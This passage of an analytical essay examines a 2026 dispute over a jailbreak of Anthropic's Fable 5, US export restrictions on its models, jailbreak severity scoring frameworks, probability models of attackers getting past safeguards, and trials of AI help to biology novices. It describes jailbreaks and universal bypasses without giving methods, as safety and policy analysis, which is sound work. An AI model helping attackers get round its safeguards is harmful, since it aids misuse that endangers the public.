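If that is right, the suspension did little to prevent the misuse Amazon had demonstrated, because anyone could get the same help from Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale. In the formula for total harm, *k* was about 1, and switching took a few seconds. Defenders, however, had no equal substitute for Mythos 5.

But Anthropic's tests show only that what the researchers obtained was harmless, not how much further someone else could have gone with the same technique or a better one. The British testers' jailbreak had worked on malicious requests, not just those in the safety margin, although it succeeded only some of the time and the testers had specialist skills.

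### The government's case

Officials seem to have worried more about what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By this reasoning, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more alarming than a large one in a weaker model's, because a wider gap might follow and expose much more dangerous abilities. Amazon's finding would then matter as a warning, even if the output was trivial.

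Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Bloomberg also saw the letter and said it gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both descriptions can be accurate if the letter named a danger but offered no evidence for it.

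A source familiar with the government's thinking also told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That demand is reasonable in principle, because a developer that has just learned of a bypass may not know how far it extends, and a pause of a few days does much less harm than a catastrophe. A 90-minute deadline is harder to defend when several models on sale could find the same flaw.

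Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick referring to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The government evidently didn't require impossible-to-bypass guardrails when it lifted the restrictions, since a fix for one jailbreak technique and a set of promises can't provide them.

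It is still unclear what standard the government applied. In his published words, Lutnick doesn't say how the risk had changed or how much of the change came from the new classifier. Amazon says it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments, so descriptions of its report come mainly from Anthropic and Moussouris. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. Evidence of such use would strengthen the government's case considerably, but only if the group got something it couldn't get elsewhere.

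Other agencies had no formal chance to test these claims before the order went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that bypass safeguards against hacking. It has four criteria: capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth (how many different tasks it works on), ease of weaponization (how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack), and discoverability (how easily an attacker could obtain it). The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as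 serious as the one below.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a similar framework. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes it as an industry-supported non-profit, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework scores each of four criteria from 0 to 3. The first two criteria measure severity and the other two measure likelihood.

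| Anthropic's draft | Forum's framework | Forum's score of 0 | Forum's score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to the model with no safeguards |
| Breadth | Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of hacking |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
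| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain is the dominant factor in both versions. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding would therefore be level 0 if Anthropic's tests are right. This doesn't independently support Anthropic's position, because the company wrote the scale after the dispute.

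The scales measure how much a jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak can become less serious as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that led a model to find it today would add nothing, because every scanner detects it.

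This is sensible for a single jailbreak, but it can hide a shared problem. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each could say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because attackers can get the same help from the other company's model. Both jailbreaks would score zero, even though fixing both would deprive attackers of a great deal of help. Someone would have to score the two jailbreaks together to detect this.

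Discoverability can also change suddenly. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but gets the maximum score as soon as someone posts it online. Anthropic lets assessors raise the final level for other reasons, such as a flaw that will take a long time to fix, but doesn't let them lower it.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on this first version in the meantime. Both scales help a developer decide what to fix first, but they cover hacking but not biology, and neither determines how much total risk would justify withdrawing a model.

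### One success among many attempts

Suppose that safeguards stop each attacker with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, and that everyone they don't stop succeeds. With *N* attackers, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^*N*.

The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is about 87% with 200 attackers and about 5% with five, but the expected number of successes falls by 99% in both cases, from 200 to 2 and from 5 to 0.05.

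For catastrophic misuse, a standard such as "stops 99% of attackers" therefore needs an estimate of how many attackers there are. If there are 200, keeping the chance that any of them succeeds to 5% requires safeguards that fail against no more than about one attacker in 3,900.

How effective safeguards look also depends on what they are compared with. Safeguards that stop 198 of 200 attackers look excellent compared with releasing the model without them, but if none of the 200 could have succeeded without the model, releasing it still adds two successful attacks. Anthropic addressed the comparison with not releasing the model when it said that its layers of defence made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on sale. If that is true, the release added little risk, although the existing risk may still have been unacceptable.

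#### Attackers who keep trying

Tests usually measure the share of attempts that safeguards stop, rather than the share of attackers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in late 2026, estimates the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, a person who made 50 independent attempts would have a 51% chance of getting through at least once, so the safeguards would stop only 49% of such people, compared with the 99% in the example. To stop 99% of them, safeguards could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

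A user may be banned long before the fiftieth attempt, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

#### Attackers who share

Attackers aren't independent of each other either. Suppose each of the 200 still has a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak alone, but whoever finds one posts it, and it works for everyone. The chance that somebody finds one is still 87%, but all 200 then get through. The expected number of successes rises from 2 to about 173, so the safeguards prevent only 13% of the harm instead of 99%.

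Sharing also makes an expensive search affordable. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI spent $14,200 without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. If 200 people split the cost of a $14,200 search, each would pay $71. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so fixing one jailbreak in either model would have achieved little.

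Fixing a jailbreak quickly limits the damage when attackers have few others to use. If the developer fixes a shared jailbreak after 20 of the 200 attackers have used it, the expected number of successes falls from 173 to about 17.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues propose estimating risk from testers' hours as part of a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is low.

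The extra harm from releasing a model can be written as

*N*(*P* − *I*)*H*,

where *N* is the number of people who try in a year and *H* is the average harm from each success. *P* is a person's chance of success with the protected model, and *I* is the chance with only the internet. The longer the testers need to evade the safeguards, the lower *P* is.

Suppose 200 novices a year attempt an attack. With only the internet, 0.5% of them would succeed, or one a year. With an unprotected model, 5% would succeed, or ten a year. The testers find that the safeguards take so long to evade that a typical novice's chance would be 1%, or two successes a year. Releasing the protected model then adds one success a year instead of nine, so the safeguards remove 89% of the added harm.

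If each success killed 100 people on average, the model would still add 100 expected deaths a year. The developer must decide beforehand whether that is acceptable. If its limit were 50 expected deaths a year, the safeguards would not meet it, even though they remove 89% of the added harm. If a universal jailbreak became public and the developer did not repair the safeguards before novices could finish their projects, *P* could rise from 1% towards 5%, and the added deaths from 100 towards 900 a year.

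The calculation is most useful for frequent, moderately harmful attacks, where investigators can estimate *N* and *H* from past cases. For catastrophes, both are close to guesses, and an estimate of *N* that is ten times too low makes the estimate of added harm ten times too low. The average also hides the worst outcomes. An average of 100 deaths could mean that every success kills about 100 people, or that one success in 10,000 kills a million people and the others kill nobody. People who want strict controls on catastrophic misuse may accept the first risk and reject the second, even though expected deaths are the same.

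In June neither Anthropic nor the government published an argument of this kind. Anthropic reported thousands of hours of testing and compared Fable 5 with other models, but didn't estimate how many attackers the safeguards would stop. Officials described a dangerous capability, but didn't estimate how much the bypass raised the chance of an attack. Such estimates would have been rough, but they would have shown whether the two sides disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

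### How much help there is to restrict

If a model without safeguards helps novices no more than the internet does, even perfect safeguards would prevent no misuse and only burden legitimate users.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial was investigator-blinded, which reduces the risk that researchers' expectations influenced the results.

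In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole process, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The difference was roughly four people against five, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices to finish. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

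The result is reassuring about models from mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a considerable effect. So few people finished that even ten successes in the AI group against five in the other wouldn't have been statistically significant. Small advantages at each step can also compound. If someone has a 30% chance of completing each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three is 2.7%. Raising each chance by a factor of 1.4, to 42%, raises the overall chance to 7.4%.

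AI seems to help much more with work on paper or on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that on biology problems that needed no laboratory, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of written laboratory instructions also found a large benefit. The need for hands-on skill probably explains much of the gap between these results and those of Hong and colleagues, though the studies also used different tasks and models.

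The laboratory trial is the more relevant evidence for judging the risk of an attack, but the models have improved since it ended in August 2025. Its results appeared in February 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5 four months later. Unless developers hold back new models for months, they will have to base safeguards on laboratory trials of older ones.
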